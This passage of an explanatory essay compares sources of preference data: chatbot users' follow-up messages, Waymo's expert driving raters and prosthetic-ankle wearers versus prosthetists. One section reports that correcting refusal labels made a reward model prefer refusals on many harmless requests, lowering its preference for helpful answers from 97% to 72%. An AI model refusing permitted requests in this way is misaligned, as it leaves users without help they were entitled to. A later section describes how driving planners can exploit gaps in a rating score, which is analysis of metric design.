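| 3 | Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| 4 | Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." |

Because praise was so rare, they also relabeled some neutral messages as positive. If a user had praised an answer within two turns of a neutral message on a similar subject, they assumed that the user had also liked the answer in between. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. The final dataset has 186,000 graded answers, of which, by these figures, roughly 55,000 (nearly 30%) are positive. In the first sample, only about one clear reaction in 18 was positive, so the broader definition of approval accounts for much of the approval in the final data.

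Some of the preference labels may record an AI judge's opinion rather than a user's. When a message was unclear, the instructions to gpt-oss-120b allowed it to look at the answer and mark it as positive if it was good or as rejected if it was poor.

In another step, Peng and colleagues deliberately overruled some users who complained when the chatbot refused a harmful request. The researchers corrected 572 labels where they considered the refusal justified. They had reason to worry about these cases, since Liu and colleagues found users in the same logs praising a chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests.

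The developers' correction affected about one label in 325, but those few hundred labels did more to set the reward model's balance between refusing and helping than the thousands of complaints around them. In tests of a smaller version with 4 billion parameters, the correction raised the share of harmful requests on which the model scored the refusal higher from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the share of harmless requests on which the model scored the helpful answer higher from 97% to 72%.

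### From grades to a score

The Bradley-Terry model needs pairs, but here each answer comes with a single grade. Peng and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to estimate three probabilities for each answer: that its grade *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. With *x* standing for the conversation and the answer, the loss for one example is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[\mathbb{1}(y > k)\log P(y > k \mid x) + \mathbb{1}(y \le k)\log\big(1 - P(y > k \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

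where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6, which is its expected grade.

Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this score is meaningful on its own, so a developer can use it to compare answers to different questions. Training respects the order of the grades without assuming they are equally spaced, but the final score does assume equal spacing, so moving from rejection to correction adds as much as moving from engagement to thanks.

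### Results against models trained on preference pairs

Peng and colleagues compared their reward model with eight others trained on preference pairs. The table shows percentage scores for the 8-billion-parameter version of their model and three of the others.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward, 8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
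| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Athene-RM, 8B | 84.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

WildReward scored highest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, and on the correctness part of PPE. It beat only one of the eight other models on RewardBench and ranked in the middle on PPE's human preferences. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would teach a reward model to give less weight to style. Users may notice errors that annotators miss, because users try to run the code.

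For datasets of the same size, reward models trained on data from ten times as many users also did consistently better, an advantage that 40 labellers could not match.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of about 20,000 prompts, the chatbot generated eight answers, and the training pushed it towards the one with the highest reward and away from the one with the lowest. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with rewards from ArmoRM. The largest gains were on Alpaca Eval (33.1 to 41.3) and Arena Hard (55.7 to 63.5). Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers on both.

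### What a benchmark score can show about users

A reward model's score on a benchmark labelled by annotators measures how often it agrees with those annotators. Suppose their labels match users' preferences on 75% of pairs. A model that matched users' preferences perfectly would score 75%, while a model that scored 90% would agree with users on only 65% to 85% of pairs. WildReward's low score on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that it serves users badly. Its high score for correctness is more useful, since most people who ask a factual question want a true answer, but it doesn't show whose taste the model has learned.

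AI judges can also fail to notice when a user's feedback has improved an answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had language models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. They then took the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, and asked a strong AI judge which revision was better. For answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, the judge chose the repaired one 80.9% of the time when a small model made the revisions, but only 54.6% when a larger model did. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. The results for real complaints are less certain, because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic test of whether a complaint had been resolved. The judge tended to fail on problems that the larger model could not fix without feedback, and seemed to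 reward changes of style instead.

A more direct test is to predict the reactions of users whose data was not used in training. Peng and colleagues came close to this with 948 real answers from WildChat, and WildReward identified the answers users had liked more accurately than the conventional models did. But two of the researchers had first removed every complaint that either of them considered a matter of personal preference, so the test mainly covers complaints that other people would share.

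Chang and colleagues tried to predict which answer each person chose in 695 side-by-side comparisons. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, whatever their size, and two recent language models with no special training did little better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised the accuracy to 64%, though that figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers selected the most useful measurements with the help of data they later tested on. The answers came from capable chatbots and were often about equally good, which makes the choices hard to predict. Even so, a reward model can do well on standard benchmarks and be poor at predicting which of two good answers a particular person will prefer.

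### Cost, coverage and the people left out

For a side-by-side comparison, the company pays to generate a second answer and the user has to read it. Follow-up messages take no extra effort from users, but a language model has to read and grade them. The company can show comparisons to a random selection of users, including those who would never have complained, whereas follow-up messages come only from people who continue the conversation.

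Follow-up messages provide feedback more often than ratings do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed how 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant. They found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the developers' messages, while only 0.6% of turns received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their automatic labels matched human ones 75% of the time.

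The balance of praise and complaint depends heavily on where the messages come from and how they are classified. In the WildChat sample, complaints outnumbered praise by 17 to 1. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, also classified users' next messages and found more than four good interactions for every bad one by July 2025. The two groups of users had different models and different purposes, and OpenAI has not disclosed its classifier's instructions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the contrast comes from the definition of a good interaction.

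Silence is hard to interpret too. Meta's experiment counted every answer without a heart as a negative example. Peng and colleagues left out most messages with no clear reaction, which avoids mistaking silence for a complaint but gives most of the weight to users who express a reaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates separately how likely a user is to like an answer and how likely she is to react to it. The paper tests this method on simulated reactions. With real ones, a 7% reaction rate could mean that 70% of users are pleased and a tenth of those react, or that 10% are pleased and most of them react. The method needs a further assumption to distinguish these cases, just as Cai and Li needed to know μ.

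Developers may also discard a clear reaction because it is too personal. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a reward model shouldn't learn that all pasta recipes should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to filter out such feedback, and it kept only 47.9% of the cases. This makes sense for a single reward model that serves everyone, but it removes much of the information about users' own wishes that annotators lack.

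In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train the chatbot without a reward model, which lets them use personal feedback. They compare the probability the chatbot first gave each word of its answer with the probability it gives that word after seeing the user's reply. If a user asks for a yes or no, receives "YES, water is wet", and objects that she wanted only yes or no, the extra words become less probable, so the training discourages them. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, one small model scored 51.9 on Alpaca Eval, up from 49.3. They also adapted chatbots to individual users, though these users were simulated.

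### Privacy and consent

Someone who picks one of two answers knows that she is expressing a preference, but someone who types "no, that's not what I need" may not realise that the company could use that complaint to train the chatbot. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but not necessarily to help decide how a model should answer other people. In Coyne's terms, their messages are evidence of what they wanted, but they give the developer no authority to claim that users chose the result. WildChat also offered free access in exchange for logs, which may have attracted people who could not afford a subscription, so the terms of consent can affect whose preferences enter the data.

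Privacy rules also limit this data. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of training, people who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, and all deleted conversations. A reward model built under the same rules would learn nothing from the users who guard their privacy most closely. No researcher on that study read a message, because software removed personal details and passed the text to automatic classifiers. This is enough for counting satisfied users, but a reward model has to train on the conversations themselves. These can include details about people who haven't agreed to their use, such as a colleague whose email a user pastes in to get help with a reply.

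Cai and Li's method can estimate attentiveness without reading any prompts, but the company must keep a record of each user's choices over time. Tracking mouse movements would involve closer monitoring. Chang and colleagues obtained consent from their crowdworkers, and note that mouse movements are readily available at scale in ordinary products. Even users who decline to rate answers would produce scrolling data when they read long ones.

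Better consent forms would not settle what users get to decide. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a critique of feedback features in chatbots, calls for companies to discuss the purpose and applications of language models with different groups of the public, instead of focusing on fitting outputs to particular users' preferences. A patient who thinks her clinic should not use a chatbot to answer medical questions can't express that view by choosing between two of its answers.

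## Self-driving cars: expert raters and passengers

A passenger in a self-driving car can't ignore a bad decision the way a chatbot user can ignore a bad answer, and the car's mistakes can injure people outside it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published driving judgments from trained raters, and other developers use them to rank and train their own systems. Separate research on passengers, mostly in simulators, has found that many people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do.

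### Waymo's raters

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe Waymo's dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. They looked for rare events, such as a cyclist losing control, furniture on the road or a car cutting across the lane. In one batch of recordings covering 6.4 million miles, an automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People reviewed these and kept about 30%, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original driving. Waymo released ratings for 479 segments and withheld those for another 1,505, which it uses to test other developers' systems.

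The raters first watch the whole video and mark the moment the car has to make its decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and software narrows these down to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three, at least one of which must show good driving. The others should show different and possibly worse decisions.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, such as hesitating over something far away. They can deduct more when several faults combine. A trajectory needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

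Raters can play the recording forward to see what other road users did next, so they know whether a pedestrian was about to step out, which a passenger could only guess. But they judge lines on a screen and cannot feel the car brake. The other road users also keep to their recorded paths, even where a different trajectory by the car would have made them react.

Xu and colleagues call the raters experts, but don't say how many there were, what experience they had or how often they agreed. In Coyne's terms, the raters mostly extend Waymo's view, because the list of deductions already takes off twice as much for a late reaction as for unnecessary braking.

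### Scoring a new plan

The rater feedback score compares a new plan with the three rated trajectories at two moments, three and five seconds ahead. If the raters gave a trajectory *s* points, the plan earns from it

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\ 0\right)}$$

Here Δ<sub>long</sub> and Δ<sub>lat</sub> are the distances between the plan and the rated trajectory, along the direction of travel and across it. Each τ is the tolerance for that distance. At 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values. A plan within both tolerances earns the full *s* points. Otherwise, the points fall tenfold each time the larger ratio of distance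 to tolerance rises by one.

The plan's score at each of the two moments is the highest of its three results. The final score is the average of these two scores, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second when a mattress appears in its lane. The raters give 9 points for braking early, 7 for swerving late and 2 for driving on. After three seconds, a new plan is 2 metres ahead of the braking trajectory, which is within the tolerance, so it scores 9. After five seconds it is 9 metres ahead, or 1.25 times the tolerance, and scores 9 × 0.1<sup>0.25</sup>, or 5.06. The other two trajectories are too far away to give it a higher score. The final score is the average of 9 and 5.06, or 7.03.

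A plan that drove into the mattress would score 4, although the raters gave that trajectory only 2. A sensible manoeuvre unlike any of the three rated trajectories would also score 4, so the measure does not distinguish a dangerous plan from a good one that the raters never considered.

### Training on the ratings

Average distance error, an older measure, is how far a plan strays on average from the car's recorded path. Across 19 systems, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between this error and the rater feedback score. They also compared two systems trained with reinforcement learning. Poutine, which used the rater feedback score as its reward, had a rater feedback score of 7.986, while AutoVLA, which was trained on distance error, had 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of reward, although the two systems had also learned from different data.

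More developers trained models on the ratings in 2026. *NORD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used about 450 rated samples and scored 7.709 on Waymo's hidden test. *DriveMA* (2026) used all 479 rated samples and scored 8.079. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) combined the raters' score with a term for distance from the recorded drive, and scored 7.91.

As of October 2026, the best published score was 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Its system writes out its reasoning before it plans a route, and a small trained controller adjusts how strongly that reasoning influences the plan. The score is 0.056 points higher than *DriveMA*'s. Raters normally deduct at least a whole point, so the lead is roughly equivalent to avoiding one minor fault in every 18 scenes.

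All these systems depend on the same 1,437 ratings, which cover three trajectories in each of 479 segments. The set is small enough that a system can learn its quirks. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, trained on 338 rated sequences and kept 100 for testing. In one version of their method, the score kept rising on the training scenes while it fell on the scenes left out of training.

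Lu and colleagues, most of whom work at the carmaker Li Auto, also identified two ways to exploit the score. A plan can stray between the third and fifth seconds without losing points, and it can score well by matching whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. They therefore scored plans at each second from the first to the fifth, and combined the three ratings with weights that did not depend on the plan. Training on this revised score raised their system's standard score on the held-out scenes from 7.70 to 8.21, compared with 7.99 when they trained on the standard score itself.

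The recorded drives, some manual and some autonomous, averaged 8.13 in the scenes that Lu and colleagues used, so a system that copied them perfectly would still fall short of what the raters liked best. Seo and Joa's 8.135 comes from different scenes, so it does not show that their system outscores those drives.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that such ratings depend on the instructions raters receive and on how the developer presents each scene. A higher score shows that a system is closer to Waymo's idea of good driving, which may not be what passengers want.

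### How people want to be driven

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) used a simple driving simulator to test whether 15 students wanted a self-driving car to drive as they did. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session, they sat as passengers while the car handled four situations from that route in four styles: their own, a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's. They rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

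The researchers did not tell the students that one of the driving styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and the order of the situations, and smoothed out expressway wobbles that might have identified the driver.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation. On average, the preferred style was significantly more defensive than the student's own (p = 0.012), but this varied with the situation. The difference was clear when a slow car forced a lane change in front of fast traffic, and when stopping at a light before a left turn. In another lane-changing situation, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. One student complained that a ride left more room than she would have, although the ride was a replay of her own driving.

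Depending on the situation, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that was actually closest. Someone guessing at random among the four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so the students had some idea of how they drove, but not a reliable one. They gave both ratings after the same ride, so they may have assumed that any driving they liked resembled theirs.

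The evidence for a general preference is modest. The main test treated repeated answers from 15 people as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator was a projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals on a table, so nobody felt the car accelerate or brake.

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) studied how a car positions itself across the lane, for example when it cuts a corner or moves away from an oncoming truck. The researchers used a full car cabin on a moving platform and recruited 42 people, ten of whom stopped because of motion sickness. The other 32 drove a rural road, supposedly to get to know it, while the researchers secretly recorded their steering.

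The participants then rode along the same road in clear and rainy weather. They experienced a replay of their own driving and three computed styles. The passive style cornered gently and moved away from oncoming trucks, the second aimed for the centre of the lane, and the sporty style cut corners.

| Style | Ride comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
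| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

People rated the passive style above their own driving on all three measures. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay of their driving, while 59% noticed some similarity and 23% noticed none. But half the participants had never used a driving simulator, and an exact replay includes any clumsy steering, which the computed styles did not have. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect how well people drove in the simulator rather than how they like to drive.

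Not everyone wants a more cautious car. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people and used it to imitate 24 others on a simulated highway. The network represents each person's style as a point in a three-dimensional space. Moving the point in one direction makes the car more aggressive and moving it in the opposite direction makes the car more cautious, while the gap to the car in front and some other habits stay much the same. Each of the 24 rode with an imitation of their own style, a more cautious version, a more aggressive version and one that differed in other respects.

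More than a quarter of participants preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution, while self-described fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version above the imitation. These patterns are tentative, as Schrum and colleagues acknowledge, because there were only 24 participants and many possible correlations. Still, a single defensive style could suit the average passenger but annoy a sizeable minority.

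### Why driving is a poor guide to preferences

Developers can try to learn what someone wants by watching her drive. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she was trying to maximise a reward, and looks for one that would make her behaviour the best choice. But she was choosing as a driver, who knows when she is about to brake, whereas a passenger has to trust that the car will. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control.

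Suppose a woman usually drives 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, but wants a gap of 2.5 seconds when she is a passenger. A reward fitted to her driving would be highest at 1.5 seconds, and recording more of her driving would not correct this. If she tried both gaps as a passenger and preferred the longer one in eight rides out of ten, the Bradley-Terry model would give the longer gap a reward 1.39 higher than the shorter one.

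Asking a passenger to describe her preferences may not help much either. If she asks for a car that drives like her, she may have in mind a more careful driver than she is. People can also respond to differences they don't notice. Only 15% of the participants in the lateral-style study clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming trucks. Yet the participants' average relaxation score fell from 0.95 to 0.66 when they met a truck during the replay of their own driving, while it hardly changed in the passive style (1.34 to 1.31). A developer would probably learn more by asking the passenger how relaxed she felt than by asking her how the car should steer.

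Recordings of her driving can still provide a starting point. Schrum and colleagues' network learns a person's style and can then adjust it, but the developer needs her judgments as a passenger to know how to adjust it. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a user's long-term preferences with requests for a conservative, neutral or aggressive ride. To test how well the system followed these requests, evaluators watched short clips and judged whether the driving matched the requested style. Their judgments show whether a ride looks conservative to an observer, but not whether a passenger enjoys it.

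Cars can also collect reactions during real journeys. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats a stretch of driving as undesirable if a person took over the controls within the next six seconds. A takeover is good evidence of alarm, but this method doesn't record mild discomfort, and someone in the back seat of a taxi cannot take over.

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, ran field studies in real traffic with 144 people. They found that breathing, camera and voice measurements were practical and reliable ways to infer passengers' emotions. A developer could use them to detect unease without interrupting the ride, but fear of a truck and dislike of the car's response to it might look the same in these measurements.

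### Comparing raters with passengers

None of these studies asked raters and passengers to judge the same trajectories, so they cannot show how often the two groups disagree. Waymo's scenes are rare emergencies, while the simulator studies covered lane changes, bends and light traffic. A passenger who likes a gentle ride might still be grateful for hard braking when a child runs into the road.

Expert raters and passengers will probably disagree about some rides. Raters deduct a point for overly cautious braking and another for inefficiency, so they might give 8 to a ride that a nervous passenger would choose over one rated 10. The sideways tolerance in Waymo's rater feedback score is also never less than half a metre, so a plan can differ by that much from a highly rated trajectory without losing points. In the lateral-style study, the passive car moved about 22 centimetres away from an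 oncoming truck, which is well within that tolerance.

Researchers could run a direct comparison, as they have for prosthetic ankles, using three trajectories from each of several hundred scenes, both ordinary and dangerous. Trained raters would score the trajectories on a screen using Waymo's deductions. Passengers who had not seen Waymo's instructions would experience the same trajectories in a moving simulator and say which they preferred.

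If the raters and passengers disagreed, the cause could be the people themselves, their instructions, or whether they judged from the car or on a screen. To separate these causes, some raters should also take the rides, some passengers should judge on the screen, and some people in each group should work without the deductions. Everyone should judge a few pairs twice under the same conditions, so that the researchers can tell disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. The researchers could also fit a reward model to each group's answers and test how differently the resulting cars drive.

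### People outside the car

Passengers may want things that are bad for pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who bear some of the risk without choosing the ride. Someone late for a flight may like a car that forces its way into traffic. Even a cautious preference can put others at risk. The 22-centimetre shift that reassures a passenger when a truck approaches also brings the car closer to a cyclist at the edge of the road.

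Waymo's raters take other road users into account by deducting points for collisions, near misses and broken traffic laws. Their criteria do not include whether those people can tell what the car is about to do, and a passenger might never notice that her car had made another driver hesitate. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove in a simulated merge with an automated car. One participant said that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do—accelerate or stop", and another complained of abrupt changes in speed. When asked how they had responded to other vehicles' behaviour, seven of 13 said they had become more conservative and five said they had taken the initiative.

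A developer could ask annotators to consider everyone's interests. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes showing people pairs of trajectories, asking which is more ethically appropriate, and fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to the answers. This makes ethics part of the reward, but the developer must still choose whose ethical judgment to use. If most annotators drive and few cycle, the reward may reflect a driver's idea of a reasonable gap when overtaking a bicycle.

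### Separate decisions about safety and comfort

One way to divide the decision is to let experts and the law set limits on safety, and let passengers choose among the trajectories τ that satisfy them:

$$\max_{\tau}\ r_{\text{passenger}}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau \in \mathcal{S}$$

where 𝒮 is the set of trajectories that meet the safety limits and *r*<sub>passenger</sub> is a reward learned from passengers' judgments of their rides. However strongly a passenger prefers a fast overtake, the car would not perform it if it brought a cyclist within the forbidden distance. If the developer simply added a safety reward to a comfort reward, a large enough gain in comfort could outweigh the danger.

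With this division, each question also goes to people who can answer it. Engineers can estimate how often a following distance leads to a crash, while passengers know whether a bend made them feel sick. Schrum and colleagues divided their system in a similar way. A neural network learns how closely a person likes to follow, and a separate controller keeps the distance within safe limits.

Waymo's score would need to change before it could serve as such a limit. A trajectory can score 8 because of one safety fault, which might endanger a pedestrian, or because it braked unnecessarily and was inefficient, which might only annoy the passenger. A developer who sees only the total cannot tell which happened. Recording each deduction separately would show this.

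Separating safety from comfort is harder, because some choices, such as the gap to the car in front, affect both. Experts cannot derive an acceptable level of risk from crash statistics alone. A lower speed past a school, for example, protects children but makes thousands of journeys longer. In Coyne's terms, engineers can supply evidence about the danger, but deciding how much of it to accept requires authority. Legislators have a better claim to that authority than a company's raters, because they answer to pedestrians as well as passengers.

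The law also permits many inconsiderate manoeuvres. Developers could ask cyclists and pedestrians to judge how the car behaves around them, and use their answers to tighten the limits. The limits would have to rule out excessive caution as well as aggression, because a passenger who asks her car to drive very slowly on a fast road may feel safer while endangering the drivers behind her.

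## Prosthetic ankles: the wearer and the prosthetist

People who wear a below-knee prosthesis feel each step, but the prosthetist who fits it has to judge it mostly by watching them walk and asking how it feels. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, Shepherd and Rouse (2020) had wearers and prosthetists judge the same ankle during the same walk. Their measurements show what a reward model would have learned from each group, although they did not train one.

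They studied stiffness, the force it takes to bend the ankle. An ankle that is too stiff jars the leg on landing and can push the knee too far back. One that is too soft lets the foot slap the ground and gives way as the body moves forward.

### Thirty-nine silent votes

Seven very active wearers and seven certified prosthetists from one rehabilitation hospital took part, and each prosthetist watched two to four of the wearers. Between walks, a small motor in the experimental ankle made it stiffer or softer by moving the support beneath a spring. The motor ran in several short bursts so that nobody could tell from the sound which way the stiffness had changed.

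Wearers first walked at different settings for about 30 minutes and named the one they liked, which became the reference. The prosthetists watched them walk at several settings and learned which were the stiffest and softest. In two of these sessions, the prosthetists asked the researchers to raise the whole test range.

The test covered 13 stiffness levels about 7% apart, from 66% to 150% of the reference. Wearers tried each level three times in random order, for 39 walks of about 15 seconds each. After every walk, the wearer pointed to an up or down arrow, out of the prosthetists' sight, to ask for a stiffer or softer ankle. The prosthetists silently drew an arrow on their own score sheets. Wearers later did 14 to 23 more walks at settings close to their preference, so the researchers could measure their consistency more precisely.

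### From arrows to a preference

For each person, Shepherd and Rouse fitted an S-shaped curve giving the chance of a "softer" answer at stiffness *s*:

$$P(\text{softer} \mid s) = \Phi\left(\frac{s - m}{c\,m}\right)$$

Here *m* is the preferred stiffness, at which the person is equally likely to ask for a softer or a stiffer ankle. The coefficient of variation, *c*, measures the person's inconsistency as a share of *m*. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. If *c* is 10% and the ankle is 10% too stiff, the person asks for a softer one 84% of the time.

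Suppose a wearer prefers an ankle stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, with a consistency score *c* of 5.6%, and a prosthetist prefers 630 for her, with a *c* of 23%. These scores and the 26% gap between the preferences are the averages Shepherd and Rouse found.

| Stiffness of the ankle | Wearer asks for softer | Prosthetist asks for softer |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 4% | 11% |
| 500 | 50% | 18% |
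| 550 | 96% | 29% |
| 630 | over 99% | 50% |
| 700 | over 99% | 69% |

At 550, the wearer almost always wants a softer ankle, while the prosthetist wants a stiffer one 71% of the time.

The gap varied widely between wearers. For two of them, the prosthetists wanted an ankle 40% to 50% stiffer than the wearer did, and for two others the prosthetists and the wearer roughly agreed. Shepherd and Rouse report a p-value below 0.001 for the average gap, but their test treated the seven prosthetists as independent. Four of them had watched the same four wearers, so one wearer who preferred an unusually soft ankle would have raised all four prosthetists' scores, which makes the size of the gap less certain than its direction.

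Prosthetists may have wanted more stiffness because the faults of a soft ankle, such as foot slap, are easier to see. They may also think an ankle that is too soft is more dangerous than one that is too stiff. Or wearers may have been reacting to something specific to this device, such as its weight, that an observer could not feel.

### When the two conferred

In the second part of the experiment, each wearer and one prosthetist talked and agreed on a stiffness, as they would in a clinic. They usually repeated this four times from different starting points. In five of the six pairs with complete data, the agreed value fell between their separate preferences but was not consistently closer to either one.

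One wearer had chosen very consistently when alone, but moved a long way towards the prosthetist's choice when they decided together, later explaining that the prosthetist possibly knew what would be best in the long term. In another pair, the prosthetist mostly let the wearer decide because the changes were too small to see. Both decisions look sensible because each person deferred where the other seemed to know more, which silent votes could not have captured.

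### What a reward would have learned

An arrow is close to a choice between a slightly softer ankle, *s* − δ, and a slightly stiffer one, *s* + δ. The simplest reward with a peak at the preferred stiffness is *r*(*s*) = −*k*(*s* − *m*)². With this reward, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(\text{softer} \mid s) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(r(s-\delta) - r(s+\delta)\big) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(4k\delta\,(s - m)\big)$$

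This curve has nearly the same shape as the one Shepherd and Rouse fitted. A reward learned from the wearer would peak at 500, and one learned from the prosthetist would peak at 630. The wearer would nearly always call 630 too stiff. One common commercial foot comes in stiffness categories about 11% apart, so the prosthetist's choice is roughly two categories stiffer than the wearer's.

*k*, which sets how sharply the reward falls away from its peak, would be about five times as high for the wearer as for the prosthetist, because the wearer's answers are more consistent. But the wearer may not care five times as much, since someone can reliably notice a difference that hardly bothers her. Shepherd and Rouse did not measure how dissatisfied wearers were with other settings.

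As with the robot arm, the more consistent judge has more influence when a developer pools the answers. If the wearer and the prosthetist give the same number of answers, "softer" and "stiffer" balance at a stiffness of 521, much closer to the wearer's 500 than to the prosthetist's 630. If four prosthetists watch each wearer, as in the larger part of the study, they supply 80% of the answers and the balance point rises to about 584.

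### Whether consistency earns the right to decide

Shepherd and Rouse suggest that when preferences conflict, repeatability may indicate whose idea of a good ankle is more valid. That is reasonable up to a point, since answers that change at random cannot all be right, but consistent answers can still be wrong, like the readings of a bathroom scale that is always three kilos too heavy. The study had no independent measure of the best stiffness, and they warn against reading too much into the difference between the groups.

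The wearers also had an easier task. They had practised more and could feel the ankle, while the prosthetists watched short walks from the side and could not ask questions. Some wearers used their knees differently, which hid the changes. The prosthetists varied widely in consistency, and one prosthetist's answers about one wearer ran in the wrong direction, so the researchers excluded those answers.

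Earlier work shows that wearers can feel small changes in ankle stiffness. Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues (2018), in *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, had eight wearers walk on a treadmill while the stiffness changed every few strides, and asked whether each change had made the ankle stiffer or softer. On average, they answered correctly 75% of the time when the change was 7.7%. A change of that size altered the ankle's maximum bend by only about 0.8 degrees, which would be very hard for an observer to see.

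The same wearers also set their preferred stiffness five times with an unmarked dial. Their choices had a coefficient of variation of 14.2%, well above the 5.6% in the later study. The two studies also had different participants and walking conditions, but the method of asking probably accounts for some of the difference. A developer who used the dial might conclude that wearers are only somewhat more consistent than prosthetists.

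High consistency makes wearers good sources of evidence about how an ankle feels, but in Coyne's terms, authority is a separate matter. Two of the eight wearers in the 2018 study had trouble with short-term memory, and one of them twice asked to have the task explained again. Such a person may need more time or a simpler question, but she still has authority because it is her leg.

### Whether wearers choose what is good for them

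The best argument for using the prosthetist's preferences is that a comfortable ankle may do harm over the years. An uneven gait can contribute to back pain and knee arthritis, and a wearer cannot feel that harm during a fitting.

In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) looked for signs that wearers' preferences track measurable benefits. Seven wearers used a dial to choose their preferred ankle stiffness at three walking speeds. On another day, they walked with the ankle at their preferred stiffness and at 15% and 30% above and below it, while the researchers measured their movements and energy use.

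Of 25 measures of movement, only the symmetry between the prosthetic and natural ankles was best near the preferred stiffness, peaking at a setting about 7% softer than the wearers had chosen. Energy use hardly changed with stiffness. Preferred stiffness showed no clear link to body weight, although manufacturers use weight to recommend a prosthetic foot.

The symmetry result supports the wearers' preference, since a much stiffer ankle would have made their gait less even. But in a separate test on ordinary ground, people walked more slowly when the ankle was softer than they liked and did not slow down when it was stiffer. The extra stiffness prosthetists prefer might therefore not slow wearers down. Clites and colleagues did not follow anyone's health over time, so the study can't show which choice is better for the knees.

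A preference can also depend on things that ankle measurements leave out. *Toward evidence-based prescription of prosthetic ankle-foot devices*, a multi-site trial published in 2026, found that a powered foot did better on several of these measures, but wearers preferred unpowered feet. The powered foot was heavier, made noise and needed frequent charging. A reward based on ankle mechanics would have given the powered foot a higher score, even though wearers liked it less and it can't improve their gait if they don't wear it.

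Preferences may also change, because people adapt how they walk to a new foot over several weeks. A setting that feels too stiff after 15 seconds might feel right after a month, or start to hurt. To find out, researchers could randomly assign wearers either their own preferred stiffness or their prosthetist's, then track their pain, joint health and use of the limb for a year or more.

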